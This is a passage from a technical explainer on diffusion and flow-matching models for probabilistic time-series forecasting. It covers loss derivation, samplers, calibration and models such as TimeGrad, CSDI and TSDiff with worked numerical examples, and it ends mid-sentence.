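For the noisy value of 1.5, this gives 1.44. The formula for conditional Gaussians gives the same result, 1.2 + 0.374 × (1.5 − 0.849), where 0.849 is the mean of the noisy values. The estimate lies between the overall mean of 1.2 and 2.12, the value we would get by assuming no noise and only undoing the shrinkage.

Predictions of the noise and of the clean value carry the same information, but their errors differ in size. An error of 0.1 in the noise means an error of 0.01 in the clean value when a_k = 0.99, but an error of about 1 when a_k = 0.01. A squared error on clean values therefore puts far more weight on very noisy inputs. Ho and colleagues found that predicting clean images gave worse samples in early experiments. Turner and colleagues see an advantage in predicting clean values, because the network then has the same target at every noise level.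 Forecasting models use both targets.

### Where the loss comes from

The noise-prediction loss is a simplified form of a bound on the log score. The exact density of an outcome is too expensive to compute, but a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound, is manageable. With the sign reversed, it reads:

−log p(y) ≤ E [ KL(q(y_K | y) ‖ p(y_K)) + Σ KL(q(y_{k−1} | y_k, y) ‖ p(y_{k−1} | y_k)) − log p(y | y_1) ]

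The sum runs from k = 2 to the last step K, q is the noising process, and p is the model that reverses it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero only if they are the same. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiffPTS*, call the three parts prior matching, denoising and reconstruction. In the standard model the first part is a constant, because both of its distributions are fixed. (It matters again in models that learn the endpoint.)

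In the denoising part, q(y_{k−1} | y_k, y) is the distribution of the slightly cleaner value when both the noisy value and the true future are known. It is a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted sum of y and y_k. The model's own step, p(y_{k−1} | y_k), is also a Gaussian but has to use an estimate in place of y. If the model's variance σ_k² is fixed, the divergence between the two depends on the network only through the squared difference of their means. Written in terms of the noise, each part of the sum becomes

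w_k · ‖ε − ε_θ(y_k, k, context)‖², with w_k = β_k² / (2σ_k² (1 − β_k)(1 − a_k))

plus a constant. Minimizing the full sum is thus close to minimizing the log score, which is proper. Ho and colleagues then dropped the weights w_k. On their schedule, with σ_k² = β_k, the weight is about 0.27 at the second noise level and 0.01 at the last, so dropping it shifts effort from the faintly noisy inputs to the very noisy ones.

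In their image experiments, the unweighted loss produced much better samples but a slightly worse bound on the log score. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 13.51 to 3.17, while the bound rose from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value.

### How a squared error can teach a whole distribution

A network that predicts future values by minimizing squared error learns only their mean, not their spread. A diffusion model also minimizes squared error, but it learns the mean of the clean value given each noisy input and noise level. How this mean changes with the input depends on the whole distribution.

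In the running example, with a_k = 0.5, the best clean estimate rises by 0.37 for each unit of y_k. If the true standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.6, it would rise by only 0.05, since nearly all the variation in the noisy value would be noise. With a standard deviation of 1.2 it would rise by 0.83. A denoiser that has learned the right slope has therefore learned the spread. For any distribution of a single value, the uncertainty that remains about the clean value is

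Var(y | y_k) = ((1 − a_k) / √a_k) × slope of ŷ at y_k

which here gives 0.707 × 0.374 = 0.265, a standard deviation of 0.51.

The same method works for distributions with several peaks. Suppose the next value is either 2 or −2, with equal probability. Ordinary regression would predict 0, which never occurs. For a noisy value of 0.5, the best clean estimate is 0.46 when a_k = 0.05, because the input is only weak evidence of which value it came from. When a_k = 0.5, with less noise, the estimate is 1.78. As the noise falls, the estimates move towards one of the peaks, and samples end at 2 or −2.

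The general link is through the score, the gradient of the log density, which has nothing to do with the scoring rules of the first section. It points towards the values that are more probable. At each noise level, the best noise estimate determines it exactly:

∇ log p_k(y_k) = −ε̂ / √(1 − a_k)

For the noisy value of 1.5, the score is −0.68/0.707 = −0.96. The noisy values are Gaussian with mean 0.849 and variance 0.68, so differentiating their log density at 1.5 gives the same score, −(1.5 − 0.849)/0.68 = −0.96. A density must integrate to 1, so the gradient of its log everywhere is enough to recover it. A denoiser that is perfect at all noise levels therefore determines the complete predictive distribution, including the dependence between future steps when y is a whole horizon.

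### Why a low loss does not guarantee calibration

These results apply to the best possible denoiser. A real one has limited capacity and data, and sampling uses a limited number of steps. Turner and colleagues cite theoretical results that bound the divergence between the data distribution and the distribution of samples for certain noising processes, so small errors need not compound. However, these bounds require many steps and an accurate denoiser.

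The loss also changes little when the learned spread is wrong. Suppose a denoiser has learned the right mean in the running example but behaves as if the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.6. Its loss at a_k = 0.5 is 0.270, about 2% above the minimum of 0.265, and the increase is below 4% at every other noise level. But its 90% intervals would contain only 83% of outcomes. The expected CRPS would rise by less than 1%, so a comparison based on CRPS could also miss the problem.

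Limited data tend to make the forecast spread too narrow. Each training context has only one observed future, so the network can learn that several were possible only by treating similar contexts alike. If it is large enough to memorize that a particular context led to 1.8, its best clean estimate there is 1.8 at every noise level. The slope of that estimate with respect to the noisy input is then zero, and the sampler returns 1.8 every time. Autoregressive networks trained on the log score can overfit in the same way.

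A network that cannot fit everything must also accept some errors to reduce others. Under the denoising loss, this balance depends on the noise levels and their weights, so there is no reason to expect the network's forecast to have the lowest CRPS it could achieve. Some newer models are trained on CRPS for this reason.

### Sampling one step at a time

To draw a forecast, the sampler starts with standard Gaussian noise y_K and goes back through the diffusion steps. Going from step k to step k − 1 with the DDPM method, also known as ancestral sampling, takes one run of the denoiser and one new draw z from a standard Gaussian:

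y_{k−1} = (y_k − (β_k / √(1 − a_k)) · ε̂) / √(1 − β_k) + σ_k z

*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) gives an equivalent description that is easier to picture. At each step, the sampler predicts the clean value from the current noisy value, then draws a slightly less noisy value as if that prediction were correct. The last step adds no noise.

If the signal share rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step of the running example, β_k is about 0.038. For a current value of 1.5, the formula gives a mean of 1.49 for the next value, and the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.19 to that mean.

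Stopping at the first clean estimate would produce forecasts that vary too little. At a_k = 0.5, the best estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.31 across noisy inputs, while the future values have one of 0.6. The missing variance, 0.36 − 0.095 = 0.265, is the uncertainty about the clean value that remains once y_k is known. Repeated small steps restore this variance, because each moves only part of the way towards the current estimate and leaves the rest undetermined.

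The variance σ_k² of the added noise is commonly set to either β_k, which is exactly right if the data are standard Gaussian, or β_k(1 − a_{k−1})/(1 − a_k), which is right if the data always take a single known value. Turner and colleagues explain that the first is generally too large and the second too small. In the step from 0.50 to 0.52, the two settings give standard deviations of 0.196 and 0.192, and the correct value is 0.194, so the choice hardly matters. Ho and colleagues also found similar results with both. But in a single jump from 0.50 to 0.90, the settings give 0.67 and 0.30, and the correct value is 0.53. A sampler that takes few steps with a fixed variance can therefore get the spread badly wrong.

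### Sampling without added noise

*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, or DDIM, changes the sampler and keeps the trained network. As the 2020 paper shows, the following step is valid for a range of noise settings σ_k:

y_{k−1} = √a_{k−1} · ŷ + √(1 − a_{k−1} − σ_k²) · ε̂ + σ_k z

With the smaller of the two DDPM variances, this becomes ancestral sampling. With σ_k = 0, the sampler adds no fresh noise and computes the next value from its estimates of the signal and the noise. Changing σ_k requires no retraining because the loss depends only on the distribution of y_k given y at each noise level separately. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that many joint processes share these distributions, so the same denoiser works for all of them.

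From 1.5, the deterministic step goes to 1.51, whereas the DDPM step had a mean of 1.49. Both the old and new values are 0.79 standard deviations above the mean at their noise levels. If the steps are small enough, the path ends at 1.2 + 0.79 × 0.6 = 1.67. For a single future value, deterministic sampling thus maps each percentile of the starting noise to the same percentile of the forecast. All the randomness is in the starting noise, so the same noise always gives the same sample path.

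A network trained with 1,000 diffusion steps can also skip levels and sample in 50 or 10 steps, since the formula works for any two levels. The table shows the effect on the running example with a perfect denoiser. In the table, √a_k follows a quarter of a cosine wave across the levels. This is one of several common schedules, and Turner and colleagues call choosing one "somewhat of a dark art".

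| Network evaluations per sample | Standard deviation of the samples (true value 0.60) | Outcomes inside the "90%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 90% |

With one evaluation, every sample equals the mean, 1.2, because pure noise contains no information about the future and the mean is the best clean estimate. The result is a point forecast. With ten evaluations, the intervals are still too narrow, even though the network's estimates are correct. Ancestral sampling with the smaller variance does somewhat worse on the same ten levels, and its samples have a standard deviation of 0.48. A published forecaster's intervals can therefore be too narrow because of its sampler alone, and running the same network with more steps is an easy way to check.

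### The equations behind the samplers

As the steps become smaller, both methods approach differential equations. Let τ be a continuous version of sampling time, running from noise to data, and let β be the noise rate at that moment. Ancestral sampling approaches a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dy = (½β·y + β·∇ log p(y)) dτ + √β dW

The last term adds a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise at each instant. DDIM approaches an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with no such term and half the push from the score:

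dy/dτ = ½β·y + ½β·∇ log p(y)

The SDE and the ODE produce the same distribution at every noise level if the score is exact. At the noisy value of 1.5, the SDE has an average drift of (0.75 − 0.96)β = −0.21β, while the ODE moves upward at 0.27β. The SDE's stronger pull towards the centre offsets the spreading effect of its added noise. If the score is imperfect, the two can give different forecasts.

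Writing sampling as an ODE allows it to be solved with standard numerical methods. The simplest, Euler's method, follows the current slope for one step, and DDIM amounts to Euler's method in suitably scaled variables. Heun's method takes a trial step, then averages the slopes at its start and end. This requires two network evaluations per step but follows a curved path more closely, so fewer steps may be enough. Su and colleagues list DPM-Solver, which also uses higher-order approximations than Euler's, among faster samplers for forecasting. Such solvers reduce the error in the table above, but they don't correct the error from a denoiser that has learned the wrong spread.

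### TEDM: diffusing along the time axis

*TEDM* (Solano-Carrillo, Naveenachandran and Niebling, 2026), a recent design for time series, merges the two kinds of steps. It starts from the EDM framework for images, which separates the choice of network, noise schedule and solver so that each can be improved independently. In EDM, the noisy value x is the clean value plus noise of standard deviation σ, and the denoiser D predicts the clean value. The score is then (D(x; σ) − x)/σ². The denoiser's output is a weighted sum of its input and the network's output, with weights that depend on σ. When there is little noise, the denoiser's output can stay close to its input, so the network only has to learn a small correction.

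TEDM uses the time axis of the series as the diffusion axis. It begins with the observed window of H values, not with noise. Each step turns the window into an estimate of the window one time step later, and after H steps the whole window lies in the future. For a single series, the update is

x_next = (1 − log(s_t σ_t / (s_{t−1} σ_{t−1}))) · x + s_t · log(σ_t / σ_{t−1}) · D(x / s_t; σ_t)

where s_t is a scale and σ_t a noise level. Other diffusion models set these in advance, but TEDM estimates them from means and variances within the observed window. If the scale stays at 1 and the noise level grows by 10%, each value moves about a tenth of the way towards its denoised version.

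Solano-Carrillo and colleagues tested TEDM on standard benchmarks with a horizon of 96 steps. On ETTh2, hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, its mean squared error was 0.214, compared with 0.419 for their adaptation of EDM with an ordinary schedule and 0.311 for the best of the five other diffusion forecasters. On exchange rates, the three errors were 0.069, 0.448 and 0.093, respectively. But on ETTh1, a similar transformer dataset, TEDM came fifth of the six diffusion models, with an error of 0.595 against 0.417 for the best. The researchers attribute this result to large, sudden changes, which conflict with the model's assumption of smooth flows. On solar power, TEDM's error was 1.061, while iTransformer, a forecaster without diffusion, had 0.203.

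All these numbers are for point forecasts. The ODE gives different futures only if it has different starting points, and TEDM's starting point is the observed window, so it returns one future per context. To get a distribution, Solano-Carrillo and colleagues switched to an SDE with the same denoiser:

| Method | CRPS, ETTh2 | CRPS, exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| TEDM, SDE sampling | 0.589 | 0.775 |
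| TEDM, quantiles from the ODE (preliminary) | 0.294 | 0.186 |
| NsDiff | 0.349 | 0.222 |

NsDiff is a 2025 diffusion forecaster that adapts its noise to each context. TEDM had less than half of NsDiff's squared error on both datasets, but its CRPS with SDE sampling was much worse. The second row uses a new method for extracting quantiles with the deterministic rule, which Solano-Carrillo and colleagues plan to explain in a later paper. With this method, coverage errors were still larger than NsDiff's. The researchers suspect that SDE sampling did worse because it depends more heavily on treating the noise in different variables as uncorrelated. Changing only how forecasts were drawn cut the CRPS by half or more, so neither accurate point forecasts nor a well-trained denoiser is evidence of a good predictive distribution.

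### Flow matching

Flow matching learns the motion from noise to data directly. It draws noise z and a real future y, and connects them with a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) · z + t · y

Here t runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the data. A point moving along this line has the constant velocity y − z, and the network u_θ learns to predict it from the current position:

L = E ‖u_θ(x_t, t, context) − (y − z)‖²

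To sample, the forecaster draws z and solves the ODE dx/dt = u_θ(x, t, context). With S Euler steps, each update is x ← x + u_θ/S. Kollovieh and colleagues use this sampler in TSFlow, their forecasting model.

The method is close to diffusion. With Gaussian noise and random pairs, the halfway point t = 0.5 mixes signal and noise equally, as a_k = 0.5 does, but the result is smaller by a factor of √2. The noisy value of 1.5 therefore becomes 1.06. The best velocity there is the clean estimate minus the noise estimate, 1.44 − 0.68 ≈ 0.77. Following this velocity for the remaining half of the time leads to 1.44, the same value that a single denoising jump gives.

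The training lines are straight, but the sampler's paths usually curve because many lines cross at each point and the network learns their average velocity, which changes along the path. In the running example, a perfect network with 16 Euler steps gives samples with a standard deviation of 0.55, and their 90% intervals contain 87% of outcomes. Flow matching alone therefore does not eliminate the error from taking too few steps.

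If each noise value z were always paired with the future 1.2 + 0.6z, no lines would cross, the velocity would be constant along each path, and one Euler step would give exactly the right distribution. Mini-batch optimal transport approximates this by pairing noise draws with data in each training batch so that the total squared distance between them is small. Kollovieh and colleagues use it for their unconditional model, which generates series without a context. For their forecasting model, they instead use a Gaussian process to bring the starting points closer to the data.

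Kollovieh and colleagues tested unconditional generation by comparing real and generated series using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of samples would have to move to become the other. Starting from ordinary white noise, TSFlow with 16 evaluations was closer to the real data than TSDiff, an earlier diffusion model, with 100 evaluations on all eight datasets. With four evaluations, TSFlow was closer on six. The two models also differ in training, so the gain is not due to the solver alone. For forecasting, they used 32 steps.

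### What sampling costs

A probabilistic forecast needs many sample paths, and each needs its own run of the sampler. Some diffusion forecasters generate one time step at a time, with a full denoising run for each step, while others denoise the whole horizon together. The table gives the number of network evaluations for 100 sample paths over 24 future steps.

| Forecaster | Evaluations for 100 paths | Evaluations in sequence if all paths run together |
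|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step diffusion, 100 diffusion steps | 100 × 24 × 100 = 240,000 | 2,400 |
| Whole-horizon diffusion, 100 diffusion steps | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 100 |
| Whole-horizon flow, 16 steps | 100 × 16 = 1,600 | 16 |
| TEDM with random sampling | 100 × 24 = 2,400 | 24 |
| DeepAR | 100 × 24 = 2,400 recurrent steps | 24 |

The last column shows the effect of batching. Sample paths don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute all 100 at the same time, and the waiting time then depends mostly on how many evaluations must run in sequence. Batching doesn't reduce the total amount of arithmetic, so the middle column matters again once the processor is full, for example when a company forecasts thousands of series at once.

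The evaluations don't all take the same amount of computation. One step of DeepAR runs a small recurrent network for a single time step, while one evaluation of a whole-horizon denoiser processes all 24 future steps and often the context too. So a 16-step flow may not be faster than DeepAR, even though it needs fewer evaluations.

Measured times vary more than one would expect from these counts. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues report the time per test batch for a 96-step horizon on ETTm2, a dataset of electricity-transformer measurements taken every 15 minutes. Diffusion-TS took 635 seconds, TMDM 26.8, TimeDiff 21.4 and NsDiff 9.8, though all four denoise the whole horizon. TEDM took 0.11 seconds, and ARMD, which learns to skip the diffusion steps, took 0.02. But TEDM's time is for one deterministic forecast per context, and 100 random paths would need about 100 times as many evaluations.

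Kollovieh and colleagues timed probabilistic forecasts on a solar power dataset using one Nvidia A100 GPU. TSFlow generated 100 sample paths of 24 hours for each of 959 test series in 24.29 units of time. Their table omits the unit. If it is seconds, the 100 paths for each series took about 0.025 seconds on average, with many series processed together. Forecasting with the unconditional model, which is adapted to the context during sampling, took 81.97 units, partly because it requires derivatives through the ODE solver.

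## How do diffusion forecasters use the past and generate the future?

To forecast, a denoiser also needs a way to take in the context and an order in which to generate the future steps. TimeGrad and its variants generate one time step at a time and carry the past forward in the state of a recurrent network. CSDI, SSSD and TimeDiff denoise the whole horizon together, with the observed values as an extra input. TSDiff learns to generate entire windows of a series without any context and conditions on the observed values only during sampling.

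### TimeGrad: a full diffusion for each time step

Rasul, Seward and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Denoising Diffusion Models for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, built TimeGrad on the same kind of recurrent loop as DeepAR, with a diffusion model in place of the Gaussian output. At each future step h, the diffusion model generates the values of all the series at that time as one vector, y_h. An LSTM network summarizes the true values up to step h − 1, along with known information such as the hour of the day, in a state r_{h−1}. The denoiser receives this state as its context, so the noise-prediction loss for one time step becomes

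L_h = E ‖ε − ε_θ(√a_k · y_h + √(1 − a_k) · ε, k, r_{h−1})‖²

Training adds this up over the horizon and adjusts the LSTM and the denoiser together.

Forecasting follows DeepAR's loop, except that drawing each sample takes a full denoising run from fresh noise, during which the LSTM's state stays fixed. The LSTM then takes the sampled vector as input and updates its state for the next time step.

Rasul and colleagues use 100 diffusion steps, with β_k rising from 0.0001 to 0.1, so about 0.6% of the signal variance remains after the last noising step. On electricity data, about 10 steps did nearly as well as 100, and using more than 100 did not improve the results.

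Rasul and colleagues argue that normalizing flows, which must be invertible, also have trouble with distributions that have separate peaks, because a continuous map from a Gaussian must leave some probability between the peaks. Diffusion's advantage here is clearest for ancestral sampling, because the deterministic sampler is also a continuous map from noise to data, although that map can be very steep between the peaks.

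All information about the past must pass through the LSTM's state, which has 40 numbers in these experiments, even for a dataset of 2,000 Wikipedia pages. Mistakes in the samples also enter the state and affect later steps. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) lists accumulated errors and heavy computation as the usual drawbacks of combining the two methods.

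How much an error grows depends on its type. In the AR(1) example, a forecaster that multiplied by 0.9 instead of 0.8 drifted further from the truth with each step. Suppose instead that the forecaster has learned the process perfectly but uses the ten-evaluation deterministic sampler from the last section, which gives the next value a standard deviation of 0.52 instead of 0.60. The standard deviation at every later step is then also 13% too small, so the intervals are too narrow by the same proportion throughout.

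### "Diffusion versus autoregressive" mixes two choices

TimeGrad is both a diffusion model and an autoregressive model. Like DeepAR, it uses the chain rule and feeds its own samples back in. "Autoregressive" describes the order in which a model generates the future, and this choice is independent of whether the model uses diffusion to represent the distribution of whatever it generates at once.

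| Order of generation | Explicit density | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| One time step at a time | DeepAR, recurrent network with a flow | TimeGrad, ScoreGrad, StochDiff |
| All steps together | Gaussian process, TimeGMM | CSDI, SSSD, TimeDiff, TSDiff |

TimeGrad and DeepAR both feed samples back into the model, so if TimeGrad beats DeepAR, the result is evidence about output distributions but not about the drawbacks of feeding samples back. If CSDI beats TimeGrad, the cause may be the order of generation or the switch from an LSTM to attention, but it can't be diffusion, because both use it.

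### ScoreGrad and StochDiff

*ScoreGrad* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps TimeGrad's recurrent loop but replaces the fixed chain of diffusion steps with a stochastic differential equation. Training draws the noise level from a continuous range, and the network learns the score given the recurrent state, which is equivalent to predicting the noise. The number of steps therefore only has to be chosen for sampling, whereas in TimeGrad it is part of the training setup.

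The sampler alternates between two kinds of step. A predictor step solves a small piece of the reverse equation and lowers the noise level. A corrector step stays at the same noise level and applies

y ← y + δ · score(y) + √(2δ) · z

where δ is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. Repeated often enough with small steps and an exact score, this update brings any set of samples to the right distribution for that noise level. At a_k = 0.5 in the running example, that distribution has mean 0.85 and variance 0.68, and if the predictor has left the samples too close together, the corrector spreads them out again. It cannot repair a wrong score, and every corrector step costs another network evaluation. On solar power data, correctors improved the forecasts under one of the equations that Yan and colleagues tried, but one type of corrector made them slightly worse under another.

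Yan and colleagues varied the number of steps from 20 to 260 on electricity data. TimeGrad did best at about 100 steps and worsened after that, while ScoreGrad changed little beyond that point. Yan and colleagues also found that training loss is a poor guide to forecast quality. On this dataset, TimeGrad had a lower loss than two of the three ScoreGrad versions but a worse CRPS-sum. The losses use different weightings and noise processes, so they are not directly comparable.

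StochDiff addresses series that differ greatly from one another, such as recordings from different patients. Liu, Wijewickrema and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Diffusion*, add a random vector z_h at each time step. One small network computes a Gaussian distribution for z_h from the LSTM's previous state. A second network does the same but also has access to the current value y_h. The loss has two parts:

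L = Σ_h [ KL(q(z_h | r_{h−1}, y_h) ‖ p(z_h | r_{h−1})) + E ‖y_h − ŷ_θ(y_{h,k}, k, z_h)‖² ]

Here q is the distribution from the network that receives y_h, p is the one from the network that doesn't, and y_{h,k} is the noisy version of y_h. The first part keeps the two distributions close, because only p is available for future steps. The second trains a denoiser that predicts the clean value and receives the past only through z_h. To forecast, StochDiff draws z_h from p, generates a sample of y_h by denoising, and passes both to the LSTM before moving to the next step.

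Liu and colleagues justify the extra vector partly by arguing that starting from single-peaked noise is limiting. That argument is weak on its own, since a standard Gaussian start can lead to two separate peaks, as the example with outcomes of 2 and −2 showed. The vector does seem to help in practice, since removing the learned distribution for z_h raised the CRPS from 0.435 to 0.505 on recordings from cochlear implant surgery. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that long-term patterns still depend on the LSTM's memory.

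Diffusion forecasters usually reduce their samples to a single forecast by taking the median. If the samples form two peaks, the median can fall between them, where outcomes are unlikely. StochDiff instead fits a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and reports the centre of the largest cluster.

### CSDI: filling in a masked grid

Tashiro, Song and colleagues (2021) designed CSDI to fill gaps in records, such as measurements from intensive care. TimeGrad is not suited to this because its recurrent network runs forward through complete data. CSDI lays out the data as a grid with one row per variable and one column per time step, and a mask marks the known cells. Forecasting is the special case in which the last H columns are unknown.

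During training, CSDI hides some of the known cells and makes them the targets. It adds noise only to the targets and leaves the other known cells clean:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(noisy targets, k, known cells, mask)‖²

CSDI's loss counts errors only on the targets. When training to fill gaps, CSDI hides random cells or copies the pattern of gaps from another record. When training to forecast, it always hides the future columns. To generate a forecast, it fills these columns with Gaussian noise and denoises them together in 50 diffusion steps, with the clean context available at every step.

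Each layer of the denoiser applies attention twice, first across the time steps of each variable and then across the variables at each time step. The denoiser also receives inputs that identify each value's time and variable.

### How a joint distribution emerges from separate errors

The CSDI loss sums squared errors over individual cells, and the added noise is independent in every cell. The denoiser still learns how future steps vary together, not just their marginal distributions, because the best estimate for one step depends on the noisy values at the others.

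The two-step AR(1) forecast has means of 1.2 and 0.96, variances of 0.36 and 0.59, and a covariance of 0.288. At a_k = 0.5, the best estimates of the clean values change with the noisy values as follows.

| | Noisy first step up by 1 | Noisy second step up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of first step | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| Estimate of second step | +0.20 | +0.49 |

The entries of 0.20 would be zero if the two future values were independent. Because they are positive, the sampler's repeated small steps pull a path's second future value up when its first happens to be high.

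A denoiser that processed each future step separately could still get both marginal distributions right, but the steps in its sample paths would be independent. Their two-step total would then have a standard deviation of 0.97 instead of 1.24. Training discourages this because ignoring the dependence between steps raises the noise-prediction loss at this noise level from 0.58 to 0.64.

As with other direct forecasters, errors can't build up as they do in TimeGrad, but the network must learn a much larger distribution at once. For 963 traffic sensors and 24 hours, one future consists of 23,112 numbers. Chen and Wang point out that diffusion does not in itself make such a distribution easier to estimate from limited data. That depends on the structure of the denoiser and on any regularization.

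### Memory, and SSSD's alternative to attention

Attention compares every pair of positions, so the whole-horizon approach can need a lot of memory. For the traffic data, CSDI uses 963 variables over 192 hours, of which 168 are past and 24 are future. Standard attention in one layer would compare about 36 million pairs of time steps (963 × 192²) and 178 million pairs of variables (192 × 963²). Storing a 32-bit number for each pair of variables in each of CSDI's eight attention heads would take 5.7 gigabytes for one layer and one training window. Attention across all cells of the variable-by-time grid at once would compare 34 billion pairs.

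For forecasting, Tashiro and colleagues therefore use an approximate form of attention that needs less computation, train on random subsets of 64 variables, and reduce the batch size from 16 to 8. Using subsets cuts the number of variable pairs by a factor of 226. The network can still learn how any two variables are related because each pair appears together in some subsets, but a dataset with many variables needs more training passes.

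SSSD avoids attention altogether. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2022), in *Diffusion-based Time Series Imputation and Forecasting with Structured State Space Models*, use layers that carry a hidden state x through time by a linear equation:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, output = Cx + Du

Here u is the layer's input, and the matrix A starts from values chosen to preserve a long history. For evenly spaced data, the calculation becomes one long convolution, which a graphics processor can compute for all time steps at once without storing a value for every pair of time steps. The layers run both forward and backward in time, so the estimate for a future step can use noisy values before and after it.

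Like CSDI, SSSD gives its denoiser the known values and a mask, and adds noise only to the part to be predicted. Unlike CSDI, it has no separate operation across variables and instead mixes them all into a shared set of features at the start. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff report that this works well up to about 100 variables, beyond which training often fails to converge. One remedy is to split the variables into groups, but separate models for the groups can't represent dependence between groups.

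### TimeDiff: better hints about the future

Forecasts from CSDI and SSSD may not join smoothly with the observed past, a problem that *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) calls boundary disharmony. A perfect denoiser would not have this problem, because the correct distribution of the first future value depends on the last observed one. In practice, the network has to learn that dependence from its inputs. TimeDiff (Shen and Kwok, 2023) makes this easier in two ways.

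The first, called autoregressive initialization, uses a linear model to turn the context into a rough forecast of the whole horizon, which the denoiser receives as an input. Despite the name, the linear model computes all the steps directly, without feeding earlier predictions back in.

The second is future mixup. During training, TimeDiff conditions the denoiser on a random blend of the true future values and features computed from the past, which gives the denoiser a more informative signal to learn from. When TimeDiff forecasts, the future values are unknown, so it conditions the denoiser on the past features alone.

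Future mixup resembles training DeepAR and TimeGrad on true previous values, and it creates a similar mismatch between training and forecasting. A denoiser that has learned to rely on some of the true future values could be too confident without them. Liu and colleagues observed that TimeDiff's samples were relatively concentrated in their comparison, but they attributed this to TimeDiff's original purpose of point forecasting.

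### TSDiff: adding the context during sampling

Training the models described so far requires specifying which values are observed and which must be predicted. Kollovieh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Predict, Refine, Synthesize*, instead trained TSDiff to generate complete windows of a single series, such as 360 consecutive hours. TSDiff uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss without context, and the same state-space layers as SSSD. To forecast the last 24 hours of such a window, the sampler steers the first 336 towards the observed values. Kollovieh and colleagues call this method observation self-guidance because it needs no second network.

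The method follows from Bayes' rule. Let y_k be the noisy version of the whole window, past and future, and let y_obs be the observed values. Then

p(y_k | y_obs) ∝ p(y_obs | y_k) · p(y_k)

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to y_k removes the constant of proportionality:

∇ log p(y_k | y_obs) = ∇ log p(y_k) + ∇ log p(y_obs | y_k)

The trained denoiser already gives the first term on the right. The second is the guidance term, which indicates how to change the noisy window so that it agrees better with the observations. Computing it requires the probability of the observed values given a noisy window, and TSDiff approximates this with its own one-step clean estimate. The Gaussian version assumes that the observations are distributed around the corresponding part of that estimate, ŷ_obs, with a variance of 1:

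log p(y_obs | y_k) ≈ −½ ‖y_obs − ŷ_obs‖² + constant

Each sampling step is then an ordinary ancestral step plus s · σ_k² times the gradient of this expression, where s sets the guidance strength. Each step takes more computation because the gradient requires differentiating through the denoiser.

In the AR(1) example, suppose the window contains only the last observed value and the next one. If the clean estimate of the last value at a_k = 0.5 is 0.9 but its observed value is 1.5, the gradient is 0.34 for the noisy last value and 0.20 for the noisy next value. The next value moves up as well, because the denoiser has learned that neighbouring values tend to be high or low together.

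### Quantile guidance

Kollovieh and colleagues also replace the Gaussian with an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose negative logarithm is the quantile loss:

log p(y_obs | y_k) ≈ −max{κ(y_obs − ŷ_obs), (κ − 1)(y_obs − ŷ_obs)} + constant

with one such term for each observed time step. The size of the pull no longer depends on the distance. It is κ upwards when the estimate is below the observation, and 1 − κ downwards when the estimate is above it. Different sample paths use different values of κ, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A path with κ = 0.9 experiences a strong upward pull and a weak downward one, so it tends to settle higher than a path with κ = 0.1.

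The quantile version aims to produce more varied forecasts, and it had a lower CRPS than the Gaussian version on all eight datasets. Kollovieh and colleagues suggest that it improved because its loss matches the evaluation metric. It is not derived from a better account of the data, since the past values are known and Bayes' rule gives no reason to treat them as high in some paths and low in others.

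### Why guided samples are inexact

The error comes from approximating p(y_obs | y_k), since Bayes' rule itself is exact. A noisy window leaves uncertainty about the clean observed values that depends on the noise level, but the Gaussian version always uses a variance of 1. In the two-value window, the correct variance can be calculated.

| Signal share a_k | Correct variance of the last value given the noisy window | Exact pull, relative to the pull with variance 1 |
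|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.2 times |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 0.90 | 0.088 | 11 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 102 times |

The exact pull grows stronger as the noise disappears, which forces the generated past to equal the observed one. No constant value of s can reproduce this. With a small s, the sampler effectively treats the observations as if they had measurement error. If the last value of 1.5 had an error variance of 1, the correct forecast would have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.68, compared with 1.2 and 0.36 for an exact observation. A large s keeps the generated past close to the observed one but pulls too hard while the window is still very noisy.

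With real data, the approximation causes further errors because it ignores the correlation of the remaining uncertainty across time steps and treats that uncertainty as Gaussian, which it need not be. If a clean value could only be 2 or −2, the one-step estimate at a high noise level would be close to 0, and a Gaussian around 0 would describe neither possibility. Kollovieh and colleagues note that their guidance is only a soft constraint, though the generated past was close to the observations for the values of s they chose.

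An older way to condition an unconditional model is to add noise to the observed values and paste them into the window at each diffusion step. This is also inexact, because the denoiser doesn't receive the clean observations until the end. At a_k = 0.5, an observed 1.5 becomes 1.06 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. Tashiro and colleagues compared this method with CSDI on intensive-care records with 10% of the measured values hidden. The CRPS was 0.360 for pasting and 0.238 for CSDI.

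Guidance is flexible because one trained model can handle different patterns of missing values. Kollovieh and colleagues trained TSDiff once per dataset, then removed half the context, either at random, from the beginning, or from the end, and made forecasts without retraining the model. They had to train a separate conditional model for each pattern to compare against it.

### Refining another model's forecast

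TSDiff can also adjust a forecast from a different model, which is useful when a company has a production system that it cannot easily change. The method starts with the observed past joined to the other model's forecast, ỹ, and defines an energy for any candidate window y:

E(y) = −log p(y) + λR(y, ỹ)

The first term is low for windows that look like real series, and the second, a squared error or quantile loss, is low for windows close to ỹ. Refinement then repeats

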